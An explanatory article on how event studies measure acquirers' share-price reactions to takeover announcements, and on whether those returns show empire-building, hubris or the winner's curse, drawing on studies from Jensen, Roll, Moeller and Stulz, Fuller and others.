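# Acquirer announcement returns and serial acquisitions as evidence of empire-building

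## What is an acquirer's announcement return, and what counts as empire-building?

An acquirer's announcement return is the change in a firm's share price over the few days around the news that it will buy another firm, minus the change expected from the overall stock market's movement. Economists use it to estimate how investors think the purchase will affect the buyer's shareholders. They have often taken a negative return as evidence of empire-building, in which managers expand a firm because they gain from its size, at shareholders' expense.

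In an acquisition, one firm (the acquirer) buys all or part of another (the target). Many studies call the acquirer the bidder, since an offer can fail. If the target's shares trade on a stock exchange, its owners can already sell at the market price, so the acquirer usually has to offer more. The difference is called the premium. The acquirer can pay with cash, from savings or borrowing, or with newly issued shares of its own. If it pays with cash, its existing shareholders still own all of the enlarged firm, which carries any new debt. If it pays with shares, they own a smaller fraction of the firm, and the target's former owners share in whatever the deal gains or loses.

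A listed firm's shares trade on an exchange, so their price can react to such news. The firm's market value is its share price times its number of shares, and it reflects what investors expect the firm to earn for its owners in the years ahead. Everything that follows depends on the assumption that investors are rational. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that if they are, the effect of an event appears in the price immediately, whereas direct measures of productivity may take months or years to show it.

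### The event study

Economists call the technique an event study. MacKinlay traces it to James Dolley, who in 1933 looked at 95 stock splits (exchanges of each share for several smaller ones) and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. Dolley used raw price changes, so a rise in the whole market could look like an effect of the split. The modern method, which removes the market's movement, dates from the late 1960s. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits it to a paper by Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll, and says event studies are still the main way to assess how a corporate decision affects shareholders' wealth. Jensen later proposed one of the best-known theories of why managers make bad acquisitions.

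Researchers first identify day 0, the day the market first learns of the deal. Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, takes this to be the day of the firm's first public announcement. Researchers then set a short event window around day 0, commonly the three trading days from −1 to +1. The window includes the day after because some firms announce after the exchange has closed, and the day before because news of the deal can leak then.

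Next comes an estimate of how the share normally behaves. The usual tool is the market model, a straight line fitted to the daily returns of the share and of a broad stock index:

R = a + b × Rm

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the market's. The slope b, or beta, measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. A beta of 1.2 means that a 1% rise in the market usually goes with a 1.2% rise in the share. The constant a, or alpha, is the share's average return on a day when the market's return is zero. Ordinary least squares estimates both, and the estimate of beta is the covariance of the two return series divided by the variance of the market's returns.

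This estimate uses only days before the event. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2003), a study of American acquisitions from 1980 to 2001, used the 200 trading days from day −205 to day −6. If the announcement days were included, a large fall on those days would lower the estimate of the normal return and make the announcement's effect look smaller than it was.

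With a and b in hand, the abnormal return on each day of the window is the actual return minus the expected one:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

The announcement return is the sum of these daily figures. Studies call it the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.

Take an invented acquirer worth $10 billion, with a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. Over three days its shares fall by 3.4% while the market rises by 0.5%. Day by day, the sum might look like this:

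| Day | Market return | Expected return (1.2 × market) | Acquirer's return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | +0.2% | +0.24% | −0.1% | −0.34% |
| 0 | +0.5% | +0.60% | −2.9% | −3.50% |
| +1 | −0.2% | −0.24% | −0.4% | −0.16% |
| Total | +0.5% | +0.60% | −3.4% | −4.00% |

The announcement return is −4.0%, somewhat worse than the share-price fall a newspaper would report, because the market's movement should have raised the price.

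Subtracting the market return removes only some of the noise, because share prices also move every day for other reasons unrelated to the deal. If the daily abnormal returns are independent, the variance of their sum is the number of days times the variance of a single day. If this acquirer's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is about 3.5%, so an abnormal return of −4.0% is not far outside what chance produces. Over 41 days the standard deviation would be nearly 13%, which is the main argument for a short window. Averaging over many deals reduces the noise much more than refining the model does. For 400 such three-day returns from deals at different times, the standard error of the average is under 0.2%.

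A short window can miss part of the market's reaction, because news can reach the price early. MacKinlay shows this with 600 quarterly earnings reports from the 30 large American firms in the Dow Jones index. When earnings beat the analysts' forecast, the shares rose by an abnormal 0.97% on the day of the report, but they had already gained 1.0% over the preceding 20 trading days as investors gradually learned the news. A three-day window would have missed most of that earlier gain. The same can happen with an acquisition that investors expect.

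### From a percentage to dollars

A percentage return does not show how much money the owners gained or lost, or where it went. Suppose the same acquirer pays $2.0 billion for a target with a market value of $1.6 billion, a premium of $400 million, or 25%. Suppose also that the target's shares earn an abnormal return of 20% on the news. The standard measures are then as follows.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
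| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement return | Sum of the acquirer's abnormal returns over the window | −4.0% |
| Dollar return | Announcement return × acquirer's market value before the deal | −$400 million |
| Loss per dollar spent | Acquirer's dollar loss ÷ price paid | 20 cents |
| Target's dollar gain | Target's abnormal return × its market value before the deal | +$320 million |
| Combined return | Sum of the two dollar figures, or that sum ÷ the firms' joint value | −$80 million, or −0.7% |

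The dollar return matters because acquirers differ so much in size. If a firm worth $100 million gains 5% on its deal and a firm worth $10 billion loses 1%, the average announcement return is +2%, but the two firms' shareholders together lose $95 million. Averaging percentages and adding up dollars can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same deals.

Usage varies a little. Moeller and colleagues use "dollar return" for the plain change in the acquirer's market value, −$340 million in the example, and "abnormal dollar return" for the market-adjusted figure. The choice of measure made little difference for the very large losses that most interested them.

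Loss per dollar spent is the acquirer's loss divided by the price of the deal. A $400 million loss works out to 20 cents per dollar spent on a $2 billion deal, but only 2 cents on a $20 billion deal.

The combined return measures whether the deal creates or destroys value for the two sets of owners together. In the example, most of the acquirer's loss is a gain to the target's owners, so an investor who held the same fraction of both firms would have lost very little. An acquirer can therefore overpay so badly that its owners end up poorer, even when the merger makes good economic sense. The measure needs a market price for both firms, so it can be calculated only for listed targets. This excludes the 48% of 1998–2001 acquisitions in the sample of Moeller and colleagues that were purchases of private firms.

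Announcement returns measure the expected effect of an offer, which is usually smaller than the effect of a finished deal because the deal may fall through. For the same reason, target shares commonly trade below the offer until a deal closes. In the example, the offer is 25% above the target's old price, but the target's shares rise by only 20%. If investors see a four-in-five chance of completion, the target's gain is four-fifths of the $400 million premium. The acquirer's fall is then discounted in the same way, and its owners would have lost $500 million if completion had been certain.

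### Why managers might want size

In a large listed firm, thousands of shareholders each own a small part, and salaried managers make the decisions. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership and control in the early 1930s. It raised a problem for economic theory, which assumed that firms maximize profit, because it was unclear why managers would maximize something that mostly goes to other people.

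William Baumol proposed in 1958 that managers maximize the value of sales rather than profit, provided that profit does not fall below some acceptable minimum. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, reconstructs how he arrived at this idea through letters with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Galbraith objected that Baumol's draft had businessmen caring about sales on one page and about profits on another. Baumol conceded the point and settled on the profit minimum as a compromise. If a firm could earn $100 million and its shareholders will tolerate $80 million, its managers can give up as much as $20 million of profit to buy extra sales. Baumol reasoned that a firm's size, unlike its profit, directly affects managers' pay and the range of activities they control. A few years later, Robin Marris recast the theory in terms of growth, with the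 risk of a takeover limiting how far managers can pursue it.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, introduced the modern terms for this general problem. A manager is the agent of the shareholders, and agency costs are what the conflict of interest between them costs the firm. In the worked example, a chief executive who owns 1% of the acquirer bears $4 million of the $400 million loss. If the pay and standing from running a larger firm are worth more than $4 million to the executive, the purchase is personally attractive even if the executive knows it is bad for the shareholders.

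Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave the version of the argument that bears most directly on acquisitions. He argued that managers have incentives to grow their firms beyond the best size, because growth puts more resources under their control and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also reward middle managers with promotions, which require a steady supply of new posts. The link between pay and sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because a board may be rewarding a manager who has run the business well.

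Jensen added that the problem should be worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow, which is the cash left over after a firm has funded every project whose expected returns, discounted at the cost of capital, exceed its cost. By definition the firm has no profitable use for this money, so the owners would do better to receive it as dividends or share buybacks. But managers have reasons to keep it, since a payout shrinks the resources they control and may force them to raise money later from investors, who would question their plans. Competition is a weak check on such a firm because, as Stulz puts the argument, managers with a reliable source of cash can waste it with little risk that the firm will fail. Jensen proposed debt as a remedy, because managers cannot quietly stop paying interest the way they can stop paying a dividend.

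An acquisition lets a company use spare cash to grow quickly. Building new plants and finding customers for them takes years, while the acquirer in the example can add a $1.6 billion business in one transaction. Jensen's main case was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The industry needed to shrink, but its ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept drilling at returns below the cost of capital, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon acquired Reliance Electric and Vydec, an office-equipment maker. Jensen counted these purchases among the least successful of the decade. He still thought they might have done society some good, even if the acquirers' own shareholders lost money, because the cash went to the targets' shareholders instead of into more unprofitable wells.

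Growth is empire-building only if managers expand the firm for the benefits they get from its size and the owners lose money as a result. Growth that managers happen to enjoy doesn't qualify on that basis alone.

### From a falling price to a motive

Using announcement returns as evidence of empire-building requires two inferences, either of which can be wrong. The first is that a fall in the acquirer's share price means the deal is bad for its shareholders. The second is that if the deal is bad for shareholders, the managers must have made it for their own benefit.

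An acquirer's share price can fall when it announces a deal, even if the deal is sound. Moeller and colleagues note that the reaction combines the value of the acquisition with whatever the announcement reveals about the acquirer. Investors may conclude that the firm has run out of good projects of its own or, if it pays with shares, that its managers think those shares are overpriced. A wasteful acquisition can also have little effect on the price when it is announced, because investors have long expected it and the price already reflects the loss.

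Managers may also make a bad deal without selfish motives, because they believe the target is worth more than the market thinks. Economists call this explanation hubris. The acquirer's share price would fall under either hubris or empire-building, and the size of the fall cannot distinguish them. Comparing firms might, because Jensen's theory implies that the worst acquisitions should come from firms with plenty of cash, unused borrowing power and few good projects, which simple overconfidence does not imply.

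## Do acquirers usually lose value when they announce a deal?

Acquirers' share prices fall at about half of all deal announcements, and the average announcement return over the past few decades is close to zero. Acquirers of listed firms have usually done worse, especially when they paid with shares, while acquirers of private firms have tended to gain. A study's average therefore depends heavily on which deals it includes.

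### The average deal and the spread around it

Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback surveyed the early evidence in 1983. According to EventStudyTools' *Event Studies in M&A Research*, an online overview of work on mergers and acquisitions (M&A), they found that targets gained about 30% in tender offers, in which the acquirer offers to buy shares directly from the target's shareholders, and about 20% in mergers, which the two firms negotiate.

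Acquirers' returns were far smaller and declining. In *What Do Returns to Acquiring Firms Tell Us?*, Fuller, Netter and Stegemoller cite work by Bradley, Desai and Kim on tender offers, which found average acquirer returns of about 4% in the 1960s, 1.3% in the 1970s and −3% in the 1980s. The combined return to acquirer and target stayed positive throughout, but more of the gain went to targets. The Williams Act of 1968 had made tender offers slower and more expensive, and in the 1980s new takeover defences, state laws and court rulings strengthened targets' bargaining position. The decline is therefore weak evidence that acquirers' managers had become more wasteful.

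Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford's *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (2001) also found a positive combined return, for mergers from 1973 to 1998. Across 3,688 deals, the average three-day return was +16% for targets, −0.7% for acquirers and +1.8% for the two together, according to EventStudyTools. The acquirers' average was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. A 2008 survey by Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn, covering more than 15,000 bids from 1980 to 2005, found an average acquirer return near zero, with about half of the reactions negative. Renneboog and Vansteenkiste's 2019 survey found a somewhat lower average of −0.83%, with a positive reaction in only 40% of deals.

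An average announcement return near zero doesn't show that managers are wasting money, because firms competing for a target may bid up the price until the winner keeps almost none of the gain. Investors also price in some deals before the announcement, which pushes the measured return toward zero.

Acquirers' returns vary widely from deal to deal. *Bidder and Target Size Effects in M&A Are Not Driven by Overconfidence* (Schneider and Spalt, 2022) examines about 27,000 American takeovers from 1981 to 2014 and finds an average three-day acquirer return of roughly +1%. The precision of its estimates implies that individual returns have a standard deviation of about 9%. If the returns followed a bell curve, about 46% of these acquirers would lose value despite the positive average, and one in six would lose more than 8%.

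### What the acquirer buys and how it pays

Combined returns can be calculated only for listed targets, but most acquisitions are of private firms or subsidiaries, which together made up about 86% of Schneider and Spalt's sample.

Fuller and colleagues (2002) compared types of target while trying to hold the acquirer constant. They measured announcement returns for 3,135 deals made from 1990 to 2000 by 539 American firms, each of which completed at least five acquisitions within three years. Of the 261 firms that bought a listed target, at least 233 also bought a private one, so the results are unlikely to come only from better-run firms choosing private targets. Fuller and colleagues measured each return over five days and subtracted the market's return. They did not estimate betas, because these firms bought so often that earlier deals would have distorted the estimates.

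| Target | All deals | Cash | Shares | Mixed payment | Number of deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed firm | −1.00% | +0.34% | −1.86% | −1.10% | 456 |
| Private firm | +2.08% | +1.62% | +2.43% | +2.48% | 2,060 |
| Subsidiary | +2.75% | +2.56% | +3.23% | +3.33% | 619 |
| All targets | +1.77% | +1.78% | +1.25% | +2.20% | 3,135 |

The loss on listed targets comes mainly from deals paid in shares. Average returns on listed targets bought with cash or mixed payment are not statistically different from zero. The median return is −0.71% for listed targets and +1.29% for private ones, the same pattern as the means, so a few extreme deals do not explain the difference. The difference is also not limited to frequent acquirers. Fuller and colleagues cite Hansen and Lott's study of 252 acquisitions, in which the acquirer's return was negative in 65% of bids for listed targets and 43%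 of bids for private ones.

The differences grow with the target's size relative to the acquirer. When the target was worth at least a fifth as much as the acquirer, acquirers' average return was −4.37% for listed targets bought with shares and +5.75% for private targets across all forms of payment.

Fuller and colleagues think that acquirers get a better price for private firms and subsidiaries because these are harder to sell. The sale of a listed firm resembles an auction with full disclosure, while the owner of a private firm may have only one or two interested buyers. In one deal from the period they studied, an adviser valuing a private hotel company explicitly deducted 20% for this reason. Such a discount would help acquirers whether they paid in cash or shares, and it would matter more for larger targets, as the data show.

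The discount does not explain why acquirers of private firms earn more when they pay with shares. This may be because the seller becomes a large shareholder in the acquirer and has good reason to monitor its managers. In a study by Chang that Fuller and colleagues cite, acquirers that paid for private targets with shares gained 4.96% if the deal created a new large shareholder and 1.77% if it didn't. Taxes may also play a part, since an owner who takes shares can defer the tax that would be due immediately on a cash sale, and might accept a lower price in return.

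Investors are usually thought to penalize acquirers that pay for listed targets with shares because they infer that the managers think the shares are overpriced. According to EventStudyTools, a 2016 study by Golubov, Petmezas and Travlos supports this explanation. The researchers estimated how far the acquirer's share price would have fallen if it had issued new shares without buying anything. After they removed that effect, acquisitions paid for in shares no longer appeared to destroy value. But overpricing can't fully explain the penalty, since the same signal should also depress returns when the target is private.

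Hansen and Lott offered an explanation for acquirers' losses that doesn't depend on the deal being bad. Many investors own shares in hundreds of firms. If they own both the acquirer and a listed target, a high premium only moves money from one of their holdings to another, and managers who serve such investors have little reason to bargain hard. If the target is private, the money leaves their portfolio, so the price matters. The argument is weaker for investors who own much more of the acquirer than of the target.

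A reasonable way to use a falling share price as evidence of empire-building is to compare the deal with others of the same type. An acquirer that loses 2% after buying a large listed firm with shares has done better than most acquirers in 1990s deals of that kind, but a 2% loss on a private target would be worse than the typical result, which was a small gain. Even within each type of target, Fuller and colleagues' regressions, which included payment method, relative size and industry, explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in returns.

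### Small and large acquirers

The acquirer's size also appears to matter. In *Do shareholders of acquiring firms gain from acquisitions?*, Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003) studied 12,023 American acquisitions from 1980 to 2001. They counted an acquirer as small if its market value would have put it in the smallest quarter of firms on the New York Stock Exchange. Shareholders of small acquirers gained $8 billion in total when the deals were announced, while those of large acquirers lost $226 billion, mostly in the merger boom of the late 1990s.

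In the version the same three economists published in 2004, small acquirers earned 2.32% on average and large ones earned 2.24 percentage points less, according to EventStudyTools. Large acquirers therefore earned about zero on average, but their dollar losses were enormous because the heaviest losses fell on some of the most valuable firms.

*Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* (2003), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the work, reports that small acquirers' announcement returns are 1.55 percentage points higher than large acquirers' in deals with the same type of target and form of payment. It suggests two reasons: shareholders of large firms have less control over managers, and a large firm's acquisition may reveal that it has run out of ways to grow on its own. In the 2004 version of their work, the three economists also suggested that managers of large firms are more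 overconfident because they credit themselves with their firms' past success.

Schneider and Spalt argue that weak control by shareholders does not explain the size effect. If it did, the effect would be good evidence of empire-building. Large acquirers tend to buy large targets, so a simple comparison of large and small acquirers also picks up the effect of target size. When Schneider and Spalt held target size constant, the largest fifth of acquirers earned about 4 points less than the smallest fifth on private firms and subsidiaries. For listed targets, large acquirers also did worse in a simple comparison, but among targets of similar size the largest acquirers earned 0.8 points more than the smallest. This advantage remained when the researchers also compared deals within the same industry and year.

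This is hard to reconcile with either explanation based on managers. An overconfident manager should overpay for listed and private targets alike, and so should a manager who wants a bigger firm at any price. Either explanation would fit only if managers of large firms were worse than their peers at buying private firms but better at buying listed ones.

Schneider and Spalt propose a simpler explanation, which they call scaling:

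Announcement return = r × T / B

Here r is the acquirer's gain or loss per dollar spent, T is the price of the target and B is the acquirer's market value before the deal. They estimate that acquirers lose about 8.3 cents per dollar spent on listed targets and gain about 6.8 cents per dollar on private firms and subsidiaries. If those figures are the same for acquirers of every size, a $200 million purchase has the following effects:

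| Acquirer's market value | Buys a listed target | Buys a private target or subsidiary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | −1.66% | +1.36% |
| $10 billion | −0.17% | +0.14% |

The small acquirer looks worse in the first column and better in the second, although both acquirers gain or lose the same number of dollars. The same formula explains why larger targets go with lower acquirer returns when the targets are listed and higher returns when they are unlisted.

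The researchers tested this in two further ways. They compared r across acquirers of different sizes and found no statistically significant differences. They also split the purchases of listed firms by payment method. In their sample, cash deals earned +0.4% on average and share deals −2.7%, so if scaling is right, the effect of size should change direction between the two groups. It did. Because every target in this test was listed, it is less likely that some hidden difference between listed and private firms produced the original result.

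The first of these tests is less conclusive than the second. r is the announcement return divided by the target's size relative to the acquirer, and the sample includes targets worth as little as 1% of the acquirer. For those deals, the division multiplies random share price movements by 100, which could easily hide real differences between large and small firms. Scaling also doesn't explain the 8.3-cent loss on listed targets. Schneider and Spalt do not deny that overconfidence or self-interest can lead to bad acquisitions, but their evidence undermines the narrower claim that large acquirers' lower returns show that their managers have worse motives.

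Listed targets also help explain how acquirers can gain on the average deal but lose money in total. They made up less than 15% of Schneider and Spalt's deals but 64% of the money spent, because the average listed target cost more than ten times as much as the average private one. Most of the money therefore went to the kind of deal on which acquirers lose, even though most deals were of the kind on which they gain. In the earlier sample of Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, purchases of listed firms cost acquirers' shareholders $257 billion, according to the NBER, which is more than the net loss on all acquisitions.

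### The improvement after 2009

Most of the evidence so far comes from deals made before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Smart Mega-Merger Deals*, Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos extended the record to 2015 and found that large deals had become much better for acquirers. Their 2017 study covers 3,150 acquisitions worth at least $500 million each, all by American firms.

| Acquirer's three-day result | 1990–2009 | 2010–2015 |
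| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean announcement return | −0.36% | +2.54% |
| Median announcement return | −0.38% | +1.34% |
| Share of deals with a positive return | 47% | 62% |
| Mean return, listed targets only | −2.44% | +2.01% |
| Mean dollar return | −$263 million | +$62 million |

Most of the improvement came from listed targets, the type that had caused the losses. Returns on large private deals rose by only 0.67 points, which could be chance. Among 21,222 smaller deals, returns again improved for listed targets but not for private ones.

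Acquirers had also changed how they paid. They used only shares in 5.5% of the large deals after 2009, compared with 35% in the 1990s. This can't explain all of the improvement in returns, because acquirers that bought listed targets entirely with cash earned 2.15% after 2009, compared with roughly zero in the 1990s. Acquirers that bought listed targets entirely with shares also had a positive average return after 2009, although there were only 29 such deals. After Alexandridis and colleagues controlled for payment, target type and other characteristics, acquirers in the later period still earned 2.4 percentage points more. The gains had not disappeared 30 days after the announcement, which is evidence that they didn't just reflect a brief burst of enthusiasm.

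The researchers attribute much of the improvement to better corporate governance, meaning the rules and incentives that keep managers accountable to shareholders. The average acquirer's board went from about 62% independent directors in the 1990s to 82% after 2009, and executives received more of their pay in shares. If managers had been buying firms for their own benefit, stronger oversight should have prevented some bad deals, so the timing fits an empire-building account of the earlier losses. But as the researchers acknowledge, governance had already improved between the 1990s and the 2000s without any rise in acquirers' returns. The financial crisis may also have made managers more cautious for reasons unrelated to governance, and cheap borrowing made it easier to pay in cash.

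It is unclear how much of this improvement lasted into the 2020s, since the sample ends in 2015. Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov (2025), as summarized by EventStudyTools, find that the average return for all acquirers has barely changed in 40 years. The part of the return that acquirers have in common rose by as much as 5 percentage points, but the part specific to each acquirer fell by a similar amount. A flat overall average is consistent with the improvement in large deals, which make up only about 13% of the deals that Alexandridis and colleagues examined. At that share, a rise of 2.9 points in the average return on large deals would add less than 0.4 points to the average for all deals.

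## Can overconfidence alone explain overpayment?

Richard Roll argued in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986) that hubris could explain both premiums and acquirers' losses even if takeovers created no value. Later evidence contradicts this extreme version, because the acquirer and target together usually gain, but it supports a weaker version in which overconfidence leads some managers to overpay.

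### Roll's argument

The market price of a listed target is in effect the first bid, so an acquirer can't expect to pay less. Suppose that this price is correct and that a takeover would add nothing to the target's value. Managers who consider buying the target will still disagree about what it is worth. Those who value it below the market price make no offer, and outsiders never learn of their estimates, so only overestimates can lead to takeovers.

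Suppose a target has a market value of $100 million, and managers' valuations of it follow a bell curve centred on $100 million with a standard deviation of $20 million. The half of these valuations below $100 million lead to no bid, and the other half average about $116 million. If managers offer what they think the target is worth, the average premium will be about 16%, even though managers as a group have no bias and the deals create no value.

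Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, sets out the three predictions Roll drew from this argument. The target's value should rise, the acquirer's value should fall, and their combined value should fall slightly because of transaction costs. If the acquirer in the example is worth $1 billion and the deal costs $1 million in fees, the target gains 16%, the acquirer loses 1.7% and the two together lose about 0.1%.

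The acquirer loses money even if its manager bargains the price down from an inflated valuation. A manager who values a $100 million target at $116 million and buys it for $108 million expects to gain $8 million but has overpaid by $8 million. A manager who understood that only valuations above the market price lead to bids would treat such a valuation as a probable mistake and, in Roll's setting, would never bid. Managers may not learn this from experience, because most make only a few takeover bids in a career.

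Errors would have to be large to explain actual premiums this way. *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests* (de Bodt, Cousin and Roll, 2016) reports an average premium of 42% for 1,935 American takeovers of listed firms from 1994 to 2014. If one manager at a time considers each target and offers the full valuation, the standard deviation of valuations would have to be about 53% of the market price to produce that premium. Competition reduces the error needed. With five bidders, the highest valuation is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so a standard deviation of about 36% would be enough.

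### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest bidder to be the one who most overestimated the value of what is for sale. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971 to explain why oil firms had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Each firm's estimate of the oil in a tract may be unbiased, but the firm with the highest estimate tends to win the auction.

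People can overpay in this way without being optimists. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average guessed value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, bidders in larger groups became more aggressive, though they should have become more cautious, since winning against many rivals is a stronger sign of having overestimated. They lost an average of $0.88 per auction, when rational bidding would have earned them $4.68.

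The same error can occur with only one bidder. Samuelson and Bazerman studied this in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (1984), using a game about buying a company. The target's value to its current owners, v, depends on an oil exploration project and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The owners know v, but the buyer doesn't. The company would be worth 1.5v under the buyer's management, so a sale would create value unless v is $0. The buyer makes one offer, b, and the owners accept if it is at least v.

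An accepted offer of $60 loses the buyer $15 on average. The owners accept only if v, the company's value to them, is $60 or less, so the companies the buyer gets are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer. For any offer b up to $100, the average v among accepted offers is b/2, which makes the company worth 0.75b to the buyer, for an average loss of 0.25b. Most people expect an offer of about $60 to be profitable because they reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and therefore $75 to the buyer. They do not account for the owners' decision to accept.

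| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Average value to owners if they accept | Average value to buyer | Buyer's average result if owners accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 20% | $10 | $15 | −$5 |
| $60 | 60% | $30 | $45 | −$15 |
| $75 | 75% | $37.50 | $56.25 | −$18.75 |

The best offer is therefore zero. Over 90% of participants offered more, and most offered between $50 and $75, whether or not they were playing for real money. Practice helped very little. When 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the result after each one, only five learned to offer $1 or less. One reason may be that buyers make money on a third of all accepted offers, and so mistake a losing strategy for bad luck.

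Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested whether people overbid because they misjudge the seller. They replaced the seller with 100 face-down cards on a computer screen, each with a value, and participants still bid too much. When the researchers presented the choices as simple lotteries, about 80% of participants chose correctly. People seem to struggle to work out, before making an offer, what will be true if it succeeds.

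Ignoring what acceptance reveals is different from being too optimistic, and it can even make people bid too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) discusses experiments by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman that varied the range of possible values and produced both overbidding and underbidding. If v lies between $100 and $250, for example, the best offer is $200, but a buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals would offer only about $181. This buyer overlooks that a higher offer would attract more valuable companies.

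Real acquirers have advisers and much more at stake, so it is unclear how far these results apply to them. Business experience is not reliable protection. Thaler cites an experiment in which managers of construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students. The experimenters concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that didn't carry over to the laboratory. The game resembles buying a private firm more than buying a listed one, because a private owner knows far more than the buyer and there is no market price to consult. If the winner's curse dominated real acquisitions, acquirers should lose most on private targets, but Fuller and colleagues found the opposite. The price discount on firms that are hard to sell may outweigh the curse, and a buyer can also inspect a private firm's accounts before agreeing to a price.

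### What the combined gains show

If hubris alone explained mergers, the combined return would be zero or slightly negative. Roll reviewed the studies available in 1986 and thought they gave no convincing reason to reject this prediction, but later, larger samples do. Andrade and colleagues found an average combined return of +1.8%, which means that investors expected the typical merger of listed firms to create value.

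Humphery-Jenner, Masulis and Swan (2016) put the gains far higher, at 15.4% of the two firms' combined assets, with acquirers receiving about 78% of them. They studied bids that failed for outside reasons to separate the value of a deal from what its announcement reveals about the acquirer. If they are right, the typical acquirer doesn't lose money. But their estimate is many times larger than ordinary combined returns, and it depends heavily on how well those failed bids represent other deals.

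An acquirer can overpay even when the combined return is positive. If a merger raises the target's value from $100 million to $110 million and the acquirer pays $116 million, the two firms' owners together gain $10 million, but the acquirer's owners lose $6 million. An acquirer can also profit from a merger and still overpay, by giving the target more of the gains than it needed to. Nagarajan, Schlingemann and colleagues make this point in *Bidder Hubris and Founder Targets* and distinguish two mistakes an overconfident manager can make. The manager may overestimate what the target would be worth on its own under the acquirer's control, or may overestimate the synergies, which are the gains from combining the firms.

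They studied the first mistake by looking at targets run by their founders. The more of a target's value came from its founder, the less the acquirer gained, which they interpret as a failure to foresee how much of that value would disappear after the sale. But the relationship was no weaker when the founder stayed on, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

Berkovitch and Narayanan (1993), in *Motives for Takeovers*, distinguished between motives by correlating the target's gain with the total gain of both firms. They reasoned that synergy, self-interest and hubris should each produce a different correlation.

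| Main motive | Total gain | Correlation between target's gain and total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synergy | Positive | Positive |
| Managers' self-interest | Negative | Negative |
| Hubris | About zero | Zero |

When a merger creates synergies, the target can bargain for part of them, so its gain grows with the total gain. When managers want a deal for their own benefit, a stronger motive leads them to accept more waste and lets the target demand a higher price. Under hubris, the premium only transfers wealth from the acquirer's shareholders to the target's, so a larger premium doesn't change the total gain.

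Berkovitch and Narayanan found that synergy was the main motive in takeovers with positive total gains, although these also showed signs of hubris. In takeovers with negative total gains, managers' self-interest appeared to be the main motive. A fall in the combined value of the two firms is therefore better evidence of empire-building than a fall in the acquirer's share price, which overconfidence would also produce.

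The test could misclassify some deals driven purely by hubris as synergy, because random movements in the target's share price affect both the target's gain and the total gain, which pushes the measured correlation upward. The negative correlation among value-destroying deals is harder to dismiss, since this bias makes a negative correlation less likely to appear.

### Measuring a manager's overconfidence

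Combined gains don't directly measure what managers believe. In 1997, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick published a study of 106 large acquisitions that tried to measure hubris in the acquirers' chief executives. As a former colleague of Hayward's recounts in *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), they counted favourable articles about each chief executive in the business press. Chief executives who had received more praise tended to pay higher premiums, as did those whose firms had recently performed well and those with higher pay relative to the firm's next-highest-paid executive, which the study used to measure self-importance. Higher hubris scores were also associated with larger losses for the acquirers' shareholders.

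These measures are indirect. Praise and good results give a chief executive reason to feel confident, but they don't show that the confidence is excessive. Thaler notes that successful acquirers in one study had beaten the market by 14.3% over the 460 days ending shortly before the merger, and he suggests that managers may mistake a run of luck for skill. That mistake could also make frequent acquirers bolder over time. The pay measure is more ambiguous. A chief executive who earns far more than any colleague may be self-important, or may dominate the board, which would also help an empire-builder. The link between hubris and premiums was stronger when the chief executive chaired the board and many directors were company insiders, which fits both overconfidence and empire-building.

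In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) studied when chief executives used their own stock options, in a sample of 394 large American firms from 1980 to 1994. Firms often pay executives partly in these options, which are rights to buy the firm's shares at a fixed price, usually within ten years. Once the options become valuable, executives normally have good reason to use them early and sell the shares, because their jobs and much of their wealth already depend on the firm. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they ever kept an option until its last year even though the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price when that year began.

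These late exercisers made an acquisition in 16% of the years they ran a firm in the sample, compared with 11% for other chief executives. Their odds of making an acquisition in a given year were 1.65 times as high. The average announcement return was −0.90% for their deals and −0.12% for everyone else's, and the gap widened to about 1.1 percentage points after adjusting for payment method and other characteristics. The late exercisers were 10.8% of the chief executives but caused 44% of the acquirers' losses, partly because they account for about 24% of the years in which a firm made an acquisition.

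The option measure helps separate overconfidence from empire-building. Managers who know that their deals will hurt the share price should want to own as little of the firm as possible, so they should exercise their options early and sell the shares. Late exercisers keep their money in the firm, which suggests that they believe in their deals. A loss caused by overconfidence doesn't show that the manager was self-serving.

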